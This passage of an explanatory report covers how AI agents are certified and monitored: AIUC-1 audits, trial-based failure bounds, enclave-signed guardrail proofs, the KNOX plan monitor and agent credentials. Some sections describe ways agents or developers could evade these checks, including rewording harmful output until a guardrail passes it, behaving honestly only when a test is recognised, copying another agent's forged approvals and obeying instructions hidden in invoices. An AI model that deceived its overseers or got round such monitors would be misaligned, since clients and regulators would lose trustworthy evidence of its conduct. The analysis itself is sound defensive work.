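Some companies that want certificates also help develop the standard. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, holds an AIUC-1 certificate and has joined the consortium behind the standard. Such companies know the technology well, but they have a reason to keep the requirements easy to meet.

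Anyone can read AIUC-1's requirements and the history of changes to them, but the audit results are less public. A company that passes receives a certificate, a full audit report and a badge, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. A client that sees only the badge can't tell how many attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded, so it should ask for the report.

There appears to be no official count of AIUC-1 certificates. Companies announce their own, and KPMG's announcement also lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as holders.

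In these announcements, companies can promise more than the certifier does. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, wrote that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled the system properly. An agent that Fieldguide set up well could still cause harm if an accounting firm gave it access to the wrong files.

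### Pairing the tests with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and taking comments until mid-January.

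The two parts would complement each other for the purchasing company's client. In a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, an accountant could check whether managers approved a sample of large payments over the past six months. AIUC's tests could show what the agent does with a forged approval, even if nobody sent it one during those months. However, both parts have to cover the same system. If the accountant examined only bank transfers and AIUC tested only the approval module, both might miss the agent's company card.

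Testing could also make it harder to produce audit reports from a template, as critics accused Delve's auditors of doing. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman argue that nobody can commoditise the scheme, because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't. This is a fair point about copying, but someone still has to choose the attacks and the pass mark, and an assessor competing for customers could choose easier ones.

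### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Its certificates concern the organisation, not the behaviour of any particular agent. The purchasing company might assess the risks each year, review every incident and name a manager to decide what the agent may spend. If the agent paid 2,000 euros on a forged approval, the company could still deserve its certificate, provided it investigated the payment and corrected the fault.

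The standard has stronger oversight of its assessors than AIUC-1 does. National accreditation boards examine the bodies that issue the certificates, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what those bodies must do. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the checklist India's board uses in these examinations. AIUC accredits its own auditors, so a client who doubts one of them has no outside board to turn to.

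The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, runs a public register called STAR, in which providers of cloud and AI services document their security and privacy controls. Its extension for AI services, STAR for AI, uses a list of AI-specific controls. The register also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and, as Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June, lets listed companies add an AIUC-1 mark. The alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so its decision to allow the mark is not an independent endorsement. Companies don't have to display the mark, so a client can't tell from its absence whether a company failed, never applied or didn't add it.

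STAR's audits of AI developers also look mainly at procedures. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, for instance, auditors check whether a model's risks determine how often and how deeply the developer has it audited, and whether the process formally includes technical audits such as red teaming, in which testers attack the model. A developer could have an excellent red-teaming procedure even if its model fails most of the attacks.

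### Rules, rates and dispositions

Certificates for agents mix claims of three kinds, which need different evidence.

| Kind of property | Example for the purchasing agent | Suitable evidence | What an assessor can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on single actions | It never pays more than 500 euros without recorded approval | Inspection of a program that can block payments | The rule holds for every payment that must pass through the program |
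| Failure rate | It pays fewer than 1% of fake invoices | Fresh, randomly chosen trials | An upper limit on the rate for a stated kind of request |
| General disposition | It is honest with the client | Varied situations, including some that tempt it to lie | How it behaved in those situations |

An assessor can often check that an agent follows a rule about single actions without predicting what the model will do. The company can put a guardrail, such as the approval module, between the agent and the bank. A guardrail is a separate program that checks the agent's actions and can block them. The approval module is ordinary code, so the assessor can read it and confirm that every payment has to pass through it. The limit would then hold whatever payment the model proposed.

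This works only if a program can check the rule reliably. "Never pay a fake invoice" is also a rule about single actions, but no simple program can recognise every fake, so in practice an assessor can only measure how often the agent is fooled.

Dispositions such as honesty are harder to test because no list of situations covers everything they require. A single lie disproves the claim that an agent never lies, but no number of truthful answers can prove it. The model's own account of its reasoning is also weak evidence because, as AIUC points out, it may not match the steps the model took. A model that can recognise tests might also behave honestly only when it recognises one.

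An assessor can still measure part of a disposition as a rate. For example, it could set up 300 different situations in which the agent orders the wrong part, and count how often the agent hides the mistake from the client. AIUC-1 similarly includes deception among the harmful outputs that testers try to provoke. A certificate based on such a test should describe the situations and give the count, because calling the agent "honest" would suggest much more than the test showed.

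### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose an assessor gives the purchasing agent *n* requests, each leading to a payment, and finds no breach of the 500-euro rule. Let *p* be the true chance that a payment breaks it. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The assessor wants the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result. At 95% confidence, that is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

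(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%, or 100 breaches in 10,000 payments. The assessor would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one breach in 10,000. A single breach in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This calculation gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality, which would give about 7% from the same 300 clean trials. The inequality is looser because it has to hold for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most from one sample to the next.

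The 95% describes the test, not this particular agent. An agent with a breach rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a certified agent has a breach rate that high also depends on how many such agents apply and how often their makers can resubmit them.

| True breach rate | Breaches expected in 10,000 payments | Chance of passing 300 trials with no breach |
|---|---|---|
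| 5% | 500 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 97% |

The bound also depends on how the assessor chose the requests. If it wrote ten requests and made 30 slightly different copies of each, the agent might treat all the copies of a request alike. In the worst case, the 300 copies amount to only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

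Even a well-chosen sample can miss a rare weakness. Suppose the agent always accepts approvals with a certain forged signature, and one request in 1,000 contains it. The agent has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials. A fraudster who discovers the weakness will put that signature on every invoice, and the breach rate for those invoices will be 100%.

Attack tests are meant to find such weaknesses. If an agent resists 3,000 independent attacks drawn at random from a large collection, the same formula puts its failure rate on that collection below 0.1%. That limit doesn't cover attacks invented later. Quarterly tests help by including new attacks, but an assessor can combine the results of four quarters only if the agent stayed the same. Otherwise, the assessor must estimate each version's failure rate from that version's trials alone.

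### When the conditions change

The bound covers only the conditions of the test. Sigman points out that an agent's behaviour can change with the context, the tools it has and the responses it gets from other systems. A result from one setting may therefore not hold in another.

An agent may also respond differently each time it receives the same request, and a fraudster can exploit this by resending a fake invoice. Suppose the agent rejects the invoice 97% of the time. A tester who sends it once will probably see a rejection, but a fraudster who sends it 30 times has a 60% chance of getting paid at least once, if each try is independent. An assessor should therefore repeat some requests and vary their wording.

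Working with other agents is a bigger change. Suppose the purchasing agent passes 300 trials alone, and the company then adds a second agent, which gets large payments through by recording false manager approvals. If the first agent can see that this works, it might start doing the same. The 3/*n* bound would still be correct for the first agent working alone, but it could be badly wrong when that agent works in a team.

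Dividing the work can also cause a check to be missed, even if no agent cheats. One agent might choose the supplier and another pay, each relying on the other to check for the approval.

An assessor could miss the problem by testing these agents separately, so it should test the whole team. AIUC's submission lists other agents and the division of work among them as possible parts of the system under assessment, and recommends recurring tests of how agents interact. But none of AIUC-1's six testing requirements is specifically about teams.

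The submission also lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including new tools, different transaction limits, a different group of customers and new interaction with other agents. AIUC generally prefers to reassess only the affected parts if someone can show that the rest is unaffected.

New conditions undermine some kinds of certificate more than others. A guardrail that blocks unapproved payments works the same way whether the agent is alone or in a team, as long as no agent can change it, forge an approval or pay by another route. Failure rates and dispositions depend much more on the conditions, so a certificate that covers them should state whether the agent worked alone in the tests and which other agents it could communicate with.

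### The case for certifying anyway

A client who rejects every certificate that can't guarantee future behaviour will usually have to rely on the company's own word, and even a modest outside test is better than that. Three hundred trials will almost certainly catch an agent that breaks the limit in 5% of payments, though they can't show that an agent is nearly perfect. If agents that break the limit that often are common, the test protects clients from most of the harm they would otherwise suffer.

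Certification can also improve an agent before any client reads the certificate. AIUC helps companies close gaps, which raises doubts about its independence, but a company that adds an approval step on its advice has a safer agent. A public list of requirements also helps, because clients can ask why a company hasn't met a particular one, and a company with a good answer has a reason to give it.

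Insurance may give AIUC a further reason to test properly. In the podcast, Dattani and the auditor from Schellman argue that insurance backing, which in AIUC's case involves Lloyd's of London, gives the tester something to lose. Gujarat's auditors had no such stake in the accuracy of their readings. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of a loss AIUC bears itself and what the policy covers. An agent that lies to a client without costing anyone money would probably never lead to a claim.

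A serious objection is that clients may stop making their own checks. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a few assessors or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If a hundred companies pass the same tests with agents built on the same model, a weakness the tests miss could affect them all at once.

The purchasing company's client can limit this risk by using the certificate only for what the tests can support. The client could rely on the assessor's inspection of the approval module for the 500-euro rule, and on fresh trials for an upper bound on how often the agent pays fake invoices. If it also wants to know whether the agent is honest, it could ask for the test scenarios and compare the agent's later reports with the bank's records.

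## Evidence from each run: proving which checks an agent passed

If the purchasing agent follows the 500-euro rule in all 300 trials, the client can estimate an upper limit on how often it breaks the rule, but still doesn't know whether this morning's payment complied. Another approach is to collect evidence while the agent works. A program checks each response or action, and hardware signs a record that the check ran. The client can verify the record for that payment even if the company rewrote the agent's prompt an hour earlier.

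### A public guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it or runs a weakened version. Users can't tell, because they see only the agent's responses. The developer won't let them inspect the agent because its prompts are trade secrets.

Their solution is to make the guardrail public and keep the agent private. A wrapper program, whose source code anyone can read, contains the guardrail and passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through it. The procedure has five steps:

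1. The developer starts the wrapper in an enclave, and the hardware records the wrapper's hash, *m*.
2. The developer loads its private agent into the wrapper. The hardware has already taken its measurement, so the agent doesn't affect *m*.
3. A user sends a request *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response *r*.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing *m* and *d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*).
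5. The user computes the hash of the public wrapper and compares it with *m*, recomputes *d* from the request and the response, and checks the signature.

The developer can change its agent every day without a new assessment, because the statement concerns only the guardrail.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in enclaves on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed statement 100 times and the response 100 times. The user's check detected every change. The user has to trust Amazon, which runs the servers and signs the statements. That is reasonable here because the developer, who is the one who might cheat, has no physical access to the chips.

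The enclave made each task 25% to 38% slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check (Llama Guard 3) | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a response, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing a response, fact test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing a statement took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave needs a larger machine to hold the guardrail and a small operating system in memory. The difference of about $130 a month is small for an agent that spends thousands of euros, but it could put off someone who runs a chatbot as a hobby.

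### Why proof of a check is not proof of safety

Of the items flagged by Llama Guard 3, the safety guardrail in these tests, 41% were safe. It also missed 46% of unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), so a user could receive a harmful response with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and reword a harmful response until it passes, rather than wait for a chance error. If each version independently had a 46% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five would pass is about 95%. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past the guardrail and then shows users the proof. They warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

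One proposal is for users to demand proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and consider good. This helps users who can't judge a guardrail themselves, but a developer can still search a well-regarded guardrail for weaknesses.

The wrapper may also have flaws. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the guardrail after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer load only prompts, not executable code.

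Two details of the experiment limit what its proofs cover. First, Llama Guard ran on a service outside the enclave. The wrapper sent the text there and acted on the answer, so the user has to trust that the service ran the model it advertises. Second, in the demonstration on Telegram, a messaging app, the signed statement covered only the response. A signed "Yes, go ahead" is of little use if nobody can prove what the question was. The general design allows the developer to include the request, and a client should insist on it.

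### KNOX: comparing every action with a plan

A guardrail that checks for harmful text won't catch an agent that e-mails a customer list to a stranger in polite language. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system that compares each of an agent's actions with a plan made for that task. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them.

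Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one such sandbox. (According to the paper's abstract, regulations require companies to use one, but its later text correctly assigns the duty to member states.) The authority must give the company written proof of what the company did in the sandbox and an exit report with the results, and it must protect the company's secrets. The Act also encourages authorities in different countries to cooperate, but it doesn't specify how to produce reliable evidence for the proof and the report. Duddu and colleagues conclude that a sandbox needs evidence that several regulators can check independently without seeing the model's weights.

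KNOX splits the agent into two models. A planner reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order, with their parameters. An executor then carries out the task. Only the executor reads web pages, e-mails and other outside material, so an attacker who hides instructions there can't change the plan.

KNOX uses the plan to produce a policy that also states which data-protection rules apply, what the agent may ask of the operating system, and when it must stop. The hardware signs the policy before the task begins. A monitor then checks every action the executor proposes against the policy. If the action fits, the tool runs. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action and records the attempt.

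The planner, executor and monitor all run in an Intel protected virtual machine, with an Nvidia H100 GPU for the models. KNOX links the entries in the record with hashes, much as a TPM does with the programs a server loads. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*, then

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ).

The hardware signs only the last value of *c* and a hash of the record's structure, which shows how the work was divided among several agents. If a company deleted an embarrassing entry, every later value of *c* would change, and the record would no longer match the signature.

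A company could still try to hide a whole run, because the record in memory disappears if the server crashes or its operator stops the process. A regulator can guard against this by collecting the signed policy before each task and treating any policy without a finished record as a failed run.

### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with simulated versions of 40 services, including Gmail and Slack, and with three executor models. The monitor makes four kinds of check:

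| Check | How the monitor decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the next tool call in the plan? | Compares hashes | 100% | 100% |
| Does the task need this system call? | Consults a fixed list | 100% | 100% |
| Has the task reached a limit or received a stop signal? | Applies fixed limits | 100% | 100% |
| Does data-protection law allow this disclosure? | Asks a language model | 82% to 100% | 90% to 96% |

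(A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to the network.)

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because two different tool calls have different hashes. An assessor can confirm that this check works by reading the code, as it could for the purchasing agent's approval module. The system-call check, however, also relied on filters in the operating system. In a test with 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74, and the filters stopped the rest. The monitor caught every violation that the executor proposed as an action, but only 48% of those that came from inside a tool that was already running.

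The legal check uses a language model because no simple program can apply the EU's data-protection law or HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. KNOX describes each disclosure by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and purpose, and the model judges whether the law permits it. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment. If only the recipient changed, to a marketing firm, the answer could be different.

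The language model's accuracy varied with the executor. When Gemma-3-12B carried out the tasks, the monitor blocked 81.8% of the forbidden disclosures. It blocked all of them for the other two executors, but the test set contained just 75 forbidden cases. By the 3/*n* rule, even 75 successes out of 75 would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 4%. The signed record proves which model judged a disclosure and what it answered, but not that the answer was right.

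A language model also writes the plan. If the planner misreads a request and plans a payment to the wrong supplier, the monitor will allow that payment and block the right one. KNOX therefore proves that the executor followed the plan, but not that the plan was sensible.

The record adds little running time. All four checks together added less than 0.1% with one agent and at most 0.42% with several. These figures are not directly comparable with the 25% to 38% for Proof-of-Guardrail, because Duddu and colleagues started from a system already running in protected hardware. They cite earlier measurements that put the overhead of that hardware below 7%. The figures for the four checks also leave out the time the language model takes to judge each disclosure.

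They suggest that a regulator could allow a system on the market only if the monitor blocks less than a set share of its actions. This rule would be easy to apply, but a low share might only mean that nobody tried hard to mislead the agent. The regulator would need to choose the attacks as well as the threshold.

### What KNOX's threat model leaves out

KNOX defends against an attacker who plants instructions in material the agent reads. It assumes that the user's request is honest and that the planner and executor are well-known open models from trusted sources. But a sandbox will often test a company's own private model. If the company had trained its planner to favour a supplier the company owned, every action could still match the plan, and the signed record would show nothing wrong.

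Physical attacks on the server are also outside the threat model. Duddu and colleagues cite one such attack, TEE.fail, and say that KNOX's guarantees will apply once manufacturers have built defences against such attacks. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside the scope of their guarantees, so a regulator should not let the company being tested run KNOX on its own premises. The server's operator may also be able to infer what an agent is doing from its timing and processor use.

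The signed policy lists the permitted system calls, but the hardware doesn't directly confirm that the operating system has installed the matching filters. Duddu and colleagues leave this gap to future work.

The record contains no model weights, but it does contain the agent's full tool calls. A regulator bound to secrecy may see these, but a client with the complete record of a negotiation could work out a good deal about the prices at which the purchasing agent stops haggling. The company could avoid this by putting a salted hash of each entry in the signed record and showing the client only the entries about payments.

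### What the purchasing agent could prove

The 500-euro rule suits this kind of evidence because a short program can decide whether a payment complies. The company could run its approval module in an enclave and have the bank pay only orders that the module has signed. If the company also published the module's code, the module could serve as the public wrapper around the private agent. For any payment above 500 euros, the module would check for a manager's digital signature on the exact supplier, amount and invoice number. It would then sign a record of each payment, any approval and its decision.

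At the end of the month, the client would compare these records with the bank's list of payments, so the company couldn't leave out an awkward payment. The agent's model and prompts would stay secret, and the company could change them as often as it liked.

KNOX's exact plan would be harder to use. When someone asks the agent to buy toner at the best price, the planner can't know the supplier or the amount until the agent has compared offers. The company could split the work into two tasks, with one plan for the search and another for a payment with fixed details. Someone would still have to check those details, because they come from suppliers' offers, which may contain hidden instructions.

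The records prove only that each action passed the rule as the company wrote it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome nobody approved. For example, a 900-euro order split into two payments would get two valid records. The company could close this gap by having the module total all payments to the same supplier over a week, provided the module keeps the total after a restart.

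No fixed rule can check whether the agent acts in the buyer's interest. Suppose the agent pays 480 euros for toner that another shop sells for 400. It may have been careless, or it may have chosen the shop for faster delivery. The company could have a second language model judge each purchase and sign its verdict. The client would then have proof that a particular model had called the purchase reasonable. To know how far to trust that verdict, the client would need to measure how often the model is wrong on fresh purchases that experts have already judged.

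A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed the request. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, two of the institute's security specialists warn that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. A manager who approves 80 payments a day may be doing this, even though all 80 signatures are genuine. A manager might also give the agent her login to save time. The agent could then approve its own payments, and the record would show her name.

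### Giving the agent its own identity

To prevent this, the agent needs its own credentials, which is still uncommon. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. Anyone who copies a shared key can use it, and the log won't show who used it.

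An identity credential for an agent can answer several different questions:

| Identity | What it establishes | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which trained weights | The hash of the language model |
| Agent | Which configuration | The hash of the prompt and the list of tools |
| Workload | Which running program | A certificate that lasts for an hour |
| Delegated authority | On whose behalf it acts, and within what limits | "For the head of purchasing, up to 500 euros per payment" |

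Otsuka and colleagues consider the third kind the most mature. Under SPIFFE, an open standard, a service on the server checks properties of a running program, such as the hash of its software package, before issuing it a short-lived certificate. Better credentials also require the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it.

Delegated authority works like a letter of authorisation. For example, a head of purchasing might allow an agent to buy office supplies until Friday, for at most 500 euros per payment. The agent's access token, a signed digital pass, names both her and the agent, so the bank's log shows that the agent paid on her authority. The agent may pass on some or all of its authority to another agent, but no more than it has. If it asks a second agent to track a delivery, it should pass on only the right to read the order's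 status.

This works for a single step but not yet for a chain. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no standard ready for everyday use lets every service trace an action back through several agents to the person who authorised it. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so a program can't reliably tell whether "order toner" is narrower than "manage supplies". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a framework in which users delegate restricted authority to agents and can trace who is accountable for each action. Companies already sell partial solutions. For instance, Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on an agent's identity and access with optional hardware monitoring.

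None of these credentials predicts what the agent will do. Suppose the purchasing agent proves to the bank that it is version 3, runs on the right server and may spend up to 500 euros. It then reads an invoice with the hidden instruction "pay this account instead". Its weights, prompt and certificate haven't changed, but it may now pay a fraudster up to that limit. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so even an exact match with a tested version doesn't determine its next action. The credential still limits the loss, because the bank will refuse a larger payment, and it shows afterwards whose agent was responsible.

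### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is still preparing its first guidance specifically for agents' identities. It began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, which was open for comment until April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a talk by one of its writers, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the programme still listed the project to demonstrate these methods as planned.

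According to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST is still deciding on the scope and whether a demonstration is the best approach. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NIST has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. It has also started a blog series, and the second post, on design principles, appeared on 27 October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). In September NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

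According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the proposed demonstration concerns agents inside businesses. NIST's specialists consider consumers' agents a harder problem, because a shop has little control over a visitor's agent and may not be able to distinguish it from a human using the same login.

The purchasing company doesn't have to wait for the guidance. The same specialists say that existing standards, including SPIFFE and the access-token standard OAuth 2.0, let a company give an agent short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The client could require these in its contract, along with a ban on letting the agent use a manager's login.
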